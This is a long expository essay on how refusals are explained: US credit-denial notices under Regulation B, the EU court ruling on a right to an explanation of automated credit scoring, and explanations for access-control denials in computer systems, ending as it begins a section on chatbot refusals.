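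A lender complies with Regulation B if its reasons are accurate and specific, whether or not the applicant understands them or can do anything about them. The educational benefit that Congress hoped for therefore depends on how applicants interpret a phrase such as "length of residence".

### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use models for credit decisions if the models are too complex for them to identify their reasons for refusing credit. The duty to state those reasons is the same whatever the technology, and a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. Under a footnote, lenders may use methods that approximate a complex model after the fact only if they can check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the most opaque models. The 2023 circular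 applied the same principle to the checklist.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and the bureau's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) contains no specific objection to either. The bureau gave three general reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

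The duty to give specific reasons did not depend on the circulars. It comes from the Act, and Regulation B still rules out "did not reach our score" as a reason. The official commentary still requires lenders to state the factors they actually used. The warning about ticking the nearest box also remains, because the 2023 circular took it from an appendix to the regulation. Lenders have lost some worked examples, such as the one about the applicant's profession, and the bureau's explicit statement that opacity is no excuse. A lender could now try to argue in court that it is, but would have to justify reading an exception for complicated models into a law that has none. The larger change is probably in enforcement. State attorneys general and other regulators can still act, but the bureau has said that it will not prioritise cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

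In 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B itself. The new rule, which took effect on 21 July, changes what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged one race or sex could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new text, the Act prohibits such practices only if somebody designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticises the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* but confirms that it doesn't change the notices.

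This matters when a notice reveals unusual factors. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant who reads "employment history" on her notice may suspect that the factor works against people of her race. Under the amended regulation, she would need evidence of intent to discriminate, which a list of factors is unlikely to provide. She may still be able to rely on state law or, if she wanted a mortgage, on the Fair Housing Act.

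Courts may still overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, in which the National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs.

A separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Businesses can still get the reasons for their own refusals, but researchers will find it harder to check whether lenders give different reasons to different groups.

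Colorado, by contrast, will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, from 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This fills a gap in the federal notice. The notice tells Rosa that missed payments counted against her, but the underlying record might show her that one of those payments was somebody else's.

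### The pass mark

Rosa would not learn why the pass mark is 85 from either the federal notice or the customer's data. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot cite a low score in place of reasons, but it does not have to disclose or justify its pass mark.

The reasons Rosa receives may not reflect the lender's pass mark. If the lender compares her with all applicants, it could raise the pass mark from 85 to 95 without changing her reasons. If it compares her with people who barely pass, a higher mark would change the comparison group and perhaps the order of her reasons, but she couldn't know that the higher mark was the cause.

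Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because her 18% risk of default exceeds its 10% limit. Her notice might list her income and debts as the reasons, and both could be accurate, specific and faithful to the model. She would still not learn that the lender gave no weight to the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid.

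## A refused phone contract in Austria: the European right to an explanation

A US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing someone. In the European Union, a person refused by software can also ask how it used her data and contest the result. The leading case began with a refused phone contract for €10 a month, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided it on 27 February 2025.

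An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 lets people obtain the data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but it must then let that person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

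Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction.

### A good score and a refusal

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to explain that logic, or at least by failing to say properly why it could not. CK had received only a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

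That ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided the company had done enough, even though CK had learned nothing new from the company. CK then went to court herself, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation against other cases.

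According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The score the company disclosed to CK showed a very good credit standing, but the company had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The "equal weighting" explanation was short and easy to understand, and CK could tell something was wrong only because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had given an equally simple but false explanation that led to a bad score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

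### What the Court requires

The Vienna court asked the CJEU in 2022 what counts as meaningful information, and whether CK must be able to verify it. The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. For automated decisions, the main purpose of this right is to let people give their view and contest the decision. The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, even if the system is complex.

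Handing over an algorithm, a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but did not make this compulsory. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The corresponding passage of the judgment mentions only which data were used.

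The Court also said that CK could use her right of access to demand the profile Dun & Bradstreet made for the phone operator, if the company had never shown it to her. If the two results really differed, the company had to explain why. A company can do this years later only if it has kept a record of how it produced both results. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, connects the right to an explanation with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start.

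The Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have allowed CK to recalculate her score. An explanation short enough for her to understand may lack the detail she needs to check it. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a legal comment on the judgment, criticises the Court for excluding in-depth technical information and calls the outcome a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions. The wording may still leave room for fuller disclosure, since the Court rejected the "mere communication" of a formula but did not rule out requiring a company to disclose one alongside an explanation.

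### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR, the person should still receive some information.

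Under this procedure, a judge could check some of what CK can't, by comparing the company's account with its formula and with other customers' scores without showing her either. But the procedure is slow and costly, and *Dun & Bradstreet* calls it burdensome. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her. Few people would go to this trouble over €10 a month, so a company that sends out poor explanations will rarely have to defend them.

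Górski reports that other European courts had also protected trade secrets, generally letting companies withhold source code and exact parameters, and ruling that people need not be able to recalculate their scores.

### Scores that somebody else uses

The operator refused CK the contract after Dun & Bradstreet supplied an assessment of her. If the operator alone had made a "decision", Dun & Bradstreet, which understood the score, might have owed her nothing under Article 22. The CJEU had closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski recounts, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

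Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a type of high-risk AI system listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment software. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Déjà vu*, a comparison of the two laws, concludes that this right complements the GDPR.

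Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski thinks this excludes credit scoring, because the revised Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data. That directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since Article 86 concerns only the listed uses, it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

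### Advice that hides a mistake

The Court wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but the kind it suggested can fail to do so. Suppose a phone company estimates each applicant's risk of missing payments. It starts at 30%, subtracts one percentage point for every €100 of monthly income and adds five points for an unpaid bill. It accepts anyone whose estimated risk is 15% or less. Lena earns €1,600 a month and has one unpaid bill on record, so her estimated risk is 30 − 16 + 5 = 19%. The company refuses her and writes: "With €400 more a month, you would have got the contract."

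The statement is true, since the extra income would bring her risk down to exactly 15%. It also gives her recourse, because she could take on more shifts and apply again. But the unpaid bill belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, Lena's risk would have been 14%, and the company would have accepted her on her current income.

The company would have sent her the same sentence if the unpaid bill had been hers, so she cannot detect the mistake from it. "Without the unpaid bill, you would have got the contract" is equally true and would have alerted her at once, but the judgment does not require the company to choose that version.

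Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank's software refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income, but the bank's figures are out of date. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio she would have needed, she can work out that hers is already low enough. But nobody can guarantee that she will get this particular explanation, because such errors tend to be random. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank simply ask her to confirm its data about her are correct.

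The GDPR already allows Lena to ask for her data, and the CJEU treats this right as separate from the right to an explanation of the logic. She should request her data, though a letter about her income gives her no reason to do so.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues examine more generally what an applicant can prove with an explanation. They compare a refusal with two standards, both of which belong to the lender. One is what the applicant would actually do, because the lender wants to accept everyone who would repay. The other is what her true risk warrants, given the facts that the lender considers and the threshold it has chosen. The model only estimates this risk, and it may be working from wrong data. This gives four levels of contestability, from weakest to strongest:

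| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for somebody with similar data | LIME |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes the wrong decision about somebody with similar data | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision about her is wrong, given the facts the lender considers | Errors in her data, disagreement between equally good models |
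| Normatively contestable | The decision misjudges what she would actually do | Relevant facts that the lender left out |

Here, "normatively" means judged by the lender's own aim, and does not imply a challenge to the lender's values. Out of 100 applicants with an 18% risk of default, about 82 would repay. A lender that refuses anyone above a 10% risk misjudges all 82, though hardly any of them could prove in advance that they would repay.

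The explanation methods in the table show how the model's output changes when the data change. To find an error, an applicant must compare this with how she thinks the output should change. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that her view is correct and ask what follows from it.

Suppose a man learns that he would have got a loan with €5 more a month. He objects that €5 can't matter and that the lender should treat two such similar people alike. If he is right, the model is wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the slightly richer person, whom the lender should also have refused. (A small difference can also be a good reason for a different decision. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old because only the latter can legally sign the contract.)

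LIME, which fits a simple approximation to the model around one case, supports an even weaker conclusion. It might show that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, when she would expect it to reduce them. If she is right and the approximation is close enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicant. But the errors may be too small to move anyone across the approval threshold, so every decision could still be correct.

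A third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision whatever else changes, such as "has an unpaid bill and earns under €2,000". Suppose an applicant believes that a high salary is enough to justify a loan, but Anchors shows that the model refuses nearly everyone with some other characteristic. If she is right and enough people have both, the model must be wrongly refusing some of them. If she has a high salary herself, the model's refusal of her application already contradicts her rule, and she does not need Anchors to show the conflict.

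Almost every model makes some mistakes, so a lender can admit to mistakes about people like the applicant and still stand by its decision about her.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Lena has a much stronger case if she can show that the unpaid bill isn't hers. The company can run its formula again without the bill, and she will pass. To stand by the refusal, the company would have to question the formula it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see their data and have "what-if" access, which lets them try a limited number of other inputs and see the model's results.

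Disagreement between models is another kind of evidence. Developers can train many models on the same records, varying choices such as the random starting point, and get nearly the same accuracy each time. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse a loan applicant and 30 accept her. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

That is a good reason for the lender to review this refusal, but it does not prove the refusal was wrong. A refusal can also be wrong when all 100 models agree, because models trained on the same distorted records can all make the same mistake. The lender must also draw the models without regard to the applicant's data, because otherwise it could pick ones that agree with its decision.

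The top level usually requires facts that the model did not consider. If software accuses a student of cheating, she can produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Lena might show that she has paid her rent on time for five years, which the company's formula ignores. But the company has no set way to weigh the extra evidence applicants may bring, so she would have to persuade somebody that her rent payments lower her risk enough.

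Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the probabilities are accurate. The proof works if both kinds of mistake count equally, which implies a threshold of 50%, but it fails for many other thresholds. Suppose a lender earns 10 from a repaid loan, loses 90 on a default and accepts anyone with a risk below 10%. Out of 100 applicants who look alike, 6 will default, so the lender accepts them all and makes 6 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into 50 with no defaulters and 50 with all 6, a risk of 12%. The lender refuses the second group, including 44 people who would have repaid. It now makes 44 mistakes, but its profit rises from 400 to 500. Letting applicants submit whatever they like is therefore safer for them than letting the lender collect more data, because they will mostly submit facts in their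 favour.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The argument is strongest for the applicant's own data, which Article 15 covers explicitly. The right to express a point of view plausibly includes a right to submit new facts, though not a right to have them change the outcome. A right to what-if access, or to figures on how far models disagree, is more doubtful. The Court suggested only that a company might say how different data would have changed the result, which it can do without letting anyone else query its model.

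### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if the person has evidence of a serious possibility of error. Such evidence should be enough to start a review without being strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard CK had a good case for a review, because two assessments of the same customer contradicted each other, even if nobody yet knew which was right.

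Counterfactuals are also more useful by this standard. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue but would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is generally reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. With the explanation, he can see that his diagnosis is relevant and why the model probably misjudged him.

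In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the diagnosis is a relevant fact missing from the model, so it could reach the top level. The counterfactual proves nothing by itself, but it helps Yaojun see which evidence to bring. The two papers are therefore more compatible than their different conclusions about counterfactuals suggest.

Yaojun was lucky, though, because his explanation mentioned his diet and he knew enough about iron to see the problem. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about relying on such luck, since the company chooses which counterfactual to send. Even an honest company would struggle to rule out discrimination. A hiring model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted if she were a white man, but would still have rejected if she were a white woman or a Black man. Someone would have to test each change separately and both together, and with five such characteristics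 there are 31 combinations to test.

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put their own questions to the model, with caseworkers to help them choose. This is close to the what-if access Freiesleben and colleagues want. Both proposals limit the number of questions. Huang and Grote consider this necessary to protect the model and people's private information. A limit makes the caseworkers more important, because an applicant who wastes her questions may never find the mistake.

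### The standard behind the score

Suppose the unpaid bill really is Lena's and her risk is 19%. She may still think that a company selling €10 phone contracts should accept that risk. Can she demand a justification of the 15% limit?

The phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" most naturally means a description of how the company reached its result. The CJEU also cites official guidelines that tell companies to find simple ways to explain the "rationale" or the criteria behind a decision. A rationale could include the reasons for a criterion, but the Court did not say that a company must show that its criteria are good. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that an explanation that correctly shows a model to be discriminatory is still faithful.

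If one company calculates the score and another sets the cutoff, an applicant may not even learn what the cutoff is. The scoring company could fully explain how it arrived at 19% but not know whether its client refuses people above 15%, or why.

Górski argues that the right must cover justification, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Nobody expects judges to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity, but they may not simply say that an expert has settled the matter. Górski thinks that a bank, likewise, should not be able to rely on a score alone. It should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

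The official guidelines give this some support, since they call for companies to explain why they consider the data they use relevant. Górski also mentions that Berlin's data protection authority has required a justification for an automated decision. But courts have often asked for less. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Górski takes these examples from *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a survey of European cases. General weights can mislead the person concerned. For example, income may have half the weight in a model overall, even though a poor credit history decided her case.

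Even Górski's justification might not address Lena's complaint. It would explain why income and unpaid bills are relevant to a phone contract and how the company's rules led to a refusal, but it could leave the 15% limit unjustified. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant, accurate and proportionate information about a borrower's finances, but it doesn't specify how much risk they should accept.

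Huang and Grote treat justification as a separate task, because it concerns using a model on everybody, not the decision about one person. They suggest "model cards", short public documents that report how well a model performs and which value judgements went into it. This suits a limit like Lena's, since the reasons for 15% are the same for every applicant and the company could publish them once. But a model card would be voluntary. Under the judgment, Lena can make the company explain how it arrived at 19%, though she probably can't make it justify the 15% limit.

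## Access denied: explaining permission decisions in computer systems

A computer that refuses to open a file is usually applying an exact written rule to facts it can look up, whereas Lena's phone company had to estimate whether she would pay her bills. A program could therefore give the full reason for such a refusal. Users still often see only "access denied", partly because nobody has built anything better and partly because a full explanation would help intruders as well as colleagues.

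The most flexible permission systems use attribute-based access control, which decides each request from facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. Simpler ones use a list of names or a person's role. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) describes two components, following a definition from the US standards agency NIST. The "policy decision point" checks the facts against the policy and outputs permit or deny, and the "policy enforcement point" then allows or blocks the request. Both can work without producing a reason for the decision, so explaining it requires extra software.

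A policy of this kind is a logical formula. Suppose a company lets staff open a personnel file in office hours, from 9:00 to 17:00, and lets the manager on call open it at any time:

allow = (staff AND office hours) OR (manager AND on call)

Joan, a staff member, tries to open the file at 22:00. The first half of the formula fails because of the hour, and the second half fails because she is neither a manager nor on call.

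### Finding the cheapest route to a yes

In *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004) present Know, a system that tells people who are denied access how they could get it. They were interested in rules that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, which can leave users baffled by a refusal.

Know represents the policy as a binary decision diagram. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with any repeated parts merged. Joan's company needs four questions:

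| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the user on the staff? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Is it office hours? | Allow | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is the user a manager? | Go to 4 | Deny |
| 4. Is the user on call? | Allow | Deny |

Joan's answers are yes, no and no, which lead to "deny". To advise her, a program can look for routes that end in "allow" and note each answer that would have to differ from hers. Know ranks the possibilities using cost functions, which express how hard each change is. Suppose the administrators set a cost of 10 for waiting until office hours, 30 for going on call, 80 for becoming a manager and 90 for leaving the staff. The diagram contains three routes:

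| What Joan would have to do | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wait until 9:00 | 10 |
| Become a manager and go on call | 110 |
| Leave the staff, become a manager and go on call | 200 |

The last route is absurd but satisfies the formula, and its high cost puts it at the bottom of the list. If nothing is secret, the message could be: "You can open this file from 9:00 tomorrow. The manager on call can open it at any time."

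Suppose the company wants to keep the on-call rule secret, because an intruder who learned of it would know whose account to steal. Know has a second policy, called a meta-policy, that governs what the feedback may disclose. If the meta-policy hides the on-call condition, the program discards both routes that depend on it. Joan then sees the message "You can open this file from 9:00 tomorrow."

That is still true, but "You can open this file only in office hours" would be false, so whoever words the messages has to be careful with "only". If Joan needs the file tonight, though, the most useful thing for her to know is that she could phone the manager on call. She could have worked this out from the full message, but none of the three routes includes it, because the search changes facts about Joan and her request and doesn't consider that someone else could open the file.

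Setting the costs also takes judgement. A cost of 10 for waiting is reasonable if Joan is finishing a report, but not if she needs a colleague's emergency contact. The administrators have to choose the number before they know who will ask and why, much as a lender has to guess which change would be easiest for an applicant. They have more control over secrecy. Kapadia (2005) explains in *Models for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* that they can tailor feedback to the threat each user seems to pose to the policy's contents. For example, the company could tell an off-duty manager about the on-call rule but keep it from a temp.

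### Policies with thousands of rules

Chowdary and Sural (2026) argue in *EXTree* that Know doesn't scale to large organisations because it derives its feedback from the policy as a whole. Their system arranges the rules as a tree. Each branching point tests one attribute, such as the user's department. A request follows the matching branches until it reaches a permission, and the system refuses it if no branch matches.

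The search for advice starts where the request failed and looks for permissions nearby. Moving back up the tree adds no penalty, but moving down a branch that doesn't match the request adds a penalty for changing the attribute that doesn't match. The default penalty is between 0 and 40 for a change in the circumstances, between 50 and 90 for a change to the user, and between 80 and 100 for a change to the resource. Administrators limit how far the search can go and how many changes it can suggest. They can also choose whether it stops at the first permission it finds or compares all those within the limits.

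The order of the tests turns out to matter a great deal. Ordinary decision trees often begin with the attribute that divides the cases most evenly. Chowdary and Sural also tried beginning with the attributes that are hardest to change, such as a person's role, and leaving the easy ones, such as a training course, until last. A request is then more likely to fail close to something the user can do something about. They compared different orders on two artificial policies and a small one modelled on healthcare, using a search that tries the cheapest changes first and stops at the first success:

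| Policy | Attributes tested first | Refusals with a suggestion | Changes per suggestion | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | Most evenly dividing | 0% | – | – |
| | Hardest to change | 95% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| | Easiest to change | 93% | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Artificial, 2,000 rules | Most evenly dividing | 80% | 7.2 | 23.8 |
| | Hardest to change | 100% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| | Easiest to change | 100% | 4.0 | 10.9 |
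| Healthcare, 6 rules | Most evenly dividing | 100% | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| | Hardest to change | 100% | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| | Easiest to change | 100% | 1.0 | 0.13 |

Testing the easiest attributes first led to suggestions that were somewhat easier to act on, but took three to six times as long as testing the hardest first. Both orders did much better than the ordinary order on the large policies.

The experiment shows that software can find suggestions quickly, but not that the suggestions help anyone. No users took part, and few people could act on advice to change nearly four facts about themselves or their request. Chowdary and Sural say they designed the system mainly for near misses. The healthcare policy is closer to that case, since one or two changes were usually enough, but it has only six rules, which an administrator could check by hand.

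### One true reason may not be enough

Know and EXTree both look for a complete set of changes that would lead to access. A simpler program might just report one rule that blocked the request. Suppose Joan's company also requires privacy training to open the file, and Joan hasn't finished it. "You can't open this file outside office hours" is then a true reason for the refusal, but the computer will refuse her again if she comes back at 9:00.

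Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often this happens when language models write the explanations. The study used seven sets of rules, four from access control and three from US benefit programmes. Because the rules were exact, a program could calculate every reason for a refusal and check whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the refusal. In a policy for sharing documents, 95% of the refusals with several reasons were like Joan's, in that fixing any one reason alone would not have reversed them. A code-hosting site's policy was the exception, because all the reasons for a refusal involved the user's role, so a user could deal with them together.

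In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, the leading commercial models mentioned enough facts that acting on them could change the decision. Small open models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. When there were four or more separate reasons, even the leading models averaged only 84%. An explanation's faithfulness (whether it cited a true reason) predicted no better than chance whether acting on the explanation could change the decision.

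An explanation can mention the right facts and still give the wrong advice. Arunkumar V asked 13 models to directly address the person who was denied access, then applied their proposed changes exactly as written. Depending on the model, this got the request approved in 8% to 56% of cases. The best remedy was to calculate the reasons from the rules first and leave only the wording to the language model. When given every reason, three of the smaller models mentioned enough facts in 95% of cases on average.

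### Administrators who grant too much

If Joan complains, an administrator has to find out which setting blocked her and decide whether to change it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied 486 real cases, some of them from question-and-answer sites, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues). *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that in 38.1% of the cases, administrators chose an insecure solution that granted more access than necessary.

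Administrators who didn't know why the computer had refused a request made many of these mistakes by changing one setting after another until the request went through. Xu and colleagues blame this largely on poor feedback from the software. Complaints probably make the problem worse, since Joan will report a change that gives her too little access, but nobody is likely to report one that gives everybody too much.

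Shen and colleagues describe a file server that wouldn't let a user download a video. The log entry was only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern. Before anyone found it, the administrator tried several other changes, including one that opened the server to all users and still didn't fix the download.

Uninformative logs are common. Shen and colleagues examined the code of five widely used server programs and found that, on the normal settings, 14.1% to 64.7% of the places where a program can refuse access write nothing to the log. Some messages that are logged are too general. The web server Apache, for example, used the same message whether it refused a request because of the user's internet address, the type of request or a setting on the server.

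They then built a tool that finds missing messages and adds details such as who made the request, what they asked for, and which setting blocked it. In a test with 32 administrators and six real problems, the improved messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1 and diagnosis time by 64.2%. The study was small and its designers were testing their own tool, but the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss. The study is much better evidence for the value of explanations than EXTree's search times, because it measured what people did with the explanations.

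Administrators can get this detail without outsiders seeing it. Joan's screen could show a short message with a reference number, and the log could record the full reason under that number. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can show the user part of the reason. Tenable's *Access Undenied on AWS* reports that since 2021 AWS error messages have been able to name the type of policy that blocked a request, such as a "service control policy", which applies across an organisation. This helps the user work out which administrator to ask, without revealing the rule itself.

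An administrator also needs to know who else would gain access from a proposed change. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* presents Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of a policy and can list every request that would go from "deny" to "permit". If the administrator planned to help Joan by deleting the office-hours condition, the list would show that all staff could then open the personnel file at night.

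### "Forbidden" or "not found"

The designers of the standard languages for access policies ran into the problem of disclosure early on. A member of a mailing list for XACML, a language that many access control systems later used, asked how users could comply with a rule requiring a balance of $5,000 if nobody told them about it. In his reply, *access control information (formerly... Strawman)*, dated 11 June 2001 in the OASIS archive, Bill Parducci asked whether the system should answer "you need $5,000 to have access" or "insufficient funds to access". The second answer reveals the kind of problem but not the threshold.

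A refusal that explains too little can keep out people who are entitled to access. *Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems* (2008) points out that a user may have all the credentials a service requires without knowing it, but that expecting servers to publish their security policies is unrealistic. Arunkumar V warns that naming every reason for a refusal can help an attacker probe the policy, and companies that run safety classifiers for chatbots share this worry. For welfare benefits, Arunkumar V thinks full disclosure is better on balance, because an applicant who is told about only one of three problems, fixes it and reapplies loses time and money.

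Chowdary and Sural used their smaller artificial policy to measure how keeping conditions secret affects the help their program can give. With 20% of the conditions hidden, the program still found a suggestion for every refusal. With half hidden, it found one for 53% of refusals, and the average cost of the suggested changes had risen from 187 to 301. With 70% hidden, it found none. Real administrators would choose which conditions to hide, so the effect could be quite different. Hiding only a few clearance levels that no ordinary user could obtain anyway may have almost no effect on the suggestions.

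Even a bare refusal can reveal information. If a system offers advice whenever it can, a refusal without advice suggests that every way to gain access depends on something secret. The word "forbidden" also confirms that the requested item exists. Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009), in *Escape From the Matrix*, treat knowing that a file exists as a separate permission from reading it. In their example, if a student using software for hiring professors tries to open an applicant's page and reads "forbidden", the student learns that this person has applied, which may be the most sensitive fact on the page.

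Web servers can avoid revealing that a restricted page exists by replying "not found" (code 404) instead of "forbidden" (code 403), and the web's technical standard explicitly permits this. The reply has to be the same as for pages that don't exist, or users will soon learn to tell the two apart. But it gives a false explanation to users who lack permission, and they may spend an hour looking for a typing error instead of asking for access.

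nilsnh.no's *Access control design* (2024) describes a workplace that went further and made folders invisible to anyone who couldn't open them. People kept mentioning files in conversation that some of their colleagues had never seen. When staff asked for access to several folders, they were sometimes told that they had it and found out much later that one was still missing. They couldn't have noticed earlier, because a missing folder looked exactly like one that had never existed.

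A message such as "This page doesn't exist, or you don't have permission to see it" is true and doesn't confirm that the page exists. If it includes a contact, a colleague with a legitimate need can ask for access. I think this is usually better than a plain "not found", which is false when the page exists, though it won't help someone who has never heard of the page.

### What the rule is for

All these messages, even the most detailed, explain a refusal by stating a rule. Joan can learn that she must wait until 9:00, but not why the company restricts access by time. Perhaps someone in the personnel office checks who opens the files, and nobody is there at night to do it. The formula doesn't contain this purpose, so no search of the formula could find it.

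Fisler and Krishnamurthi interviewed twelve professors about who should see what in the hiring software. Many of the professors' reasons could not be expressed in a table of permissions. One reason was that postdoctoral researchers should not see the applications because they might be competing for the same jobs. One professor defended a rule only by saying that "we have to draw the line somewhere". The professors most wanted to protect the department's reputation, which appears nowhere in the rules.

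A postdoc who tried to open a job application could learn from a system like Know that she would need to be a professor. If she also knew that the rule exists to keep competitors from reading each other's files, she could point out that she isn't looking for a job. The department might still refuse, but she would have an argument for an exception.

It is also harder to notice that a rule is wrong without knowing its purpose. In Chowdary and Sural's main example, the system refuses a personnel manager with medium clearance because the rule admits such managers only if their clearance is low. One of its suggestions is to lower the manager's clearance, and it calculates only a cost for this change (70). (Another is a move to the finance department, although none of the three rules they list admits managers from there.) The policy is only a toy, but anyone who knows what clearances are for would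 suspect a mistake in a rule that gives people more access when their clearance goes down.

Fisler and Krishnamurthi recommend recording the reasons for at least some unusual permissions, such as those that give a junior person more access than a senior one, so that later maintainers of the policy will understand them. A company could record the reason for every rule and show it to the people it refuses. Joan's message might then read: "You can open this file from 9:00, when the personnel office can check who is using it." That would reveal little to an intruder. An administrator who wanted to let Joan in at night would also learn from it that somebody else would have to do the checking.

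## Chatbot refusals: published rules and experiments with users

Joan's computer applies a written rule, so a program can work out exactly why it kept her out. Chatbots usually refuse because developers have trained the underlying language model on guidance and examples until it tends to turn down certain requests. The model then generates an explanation, but nobody calculates the reason first, so the explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong.

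### What developers want a model to disclose

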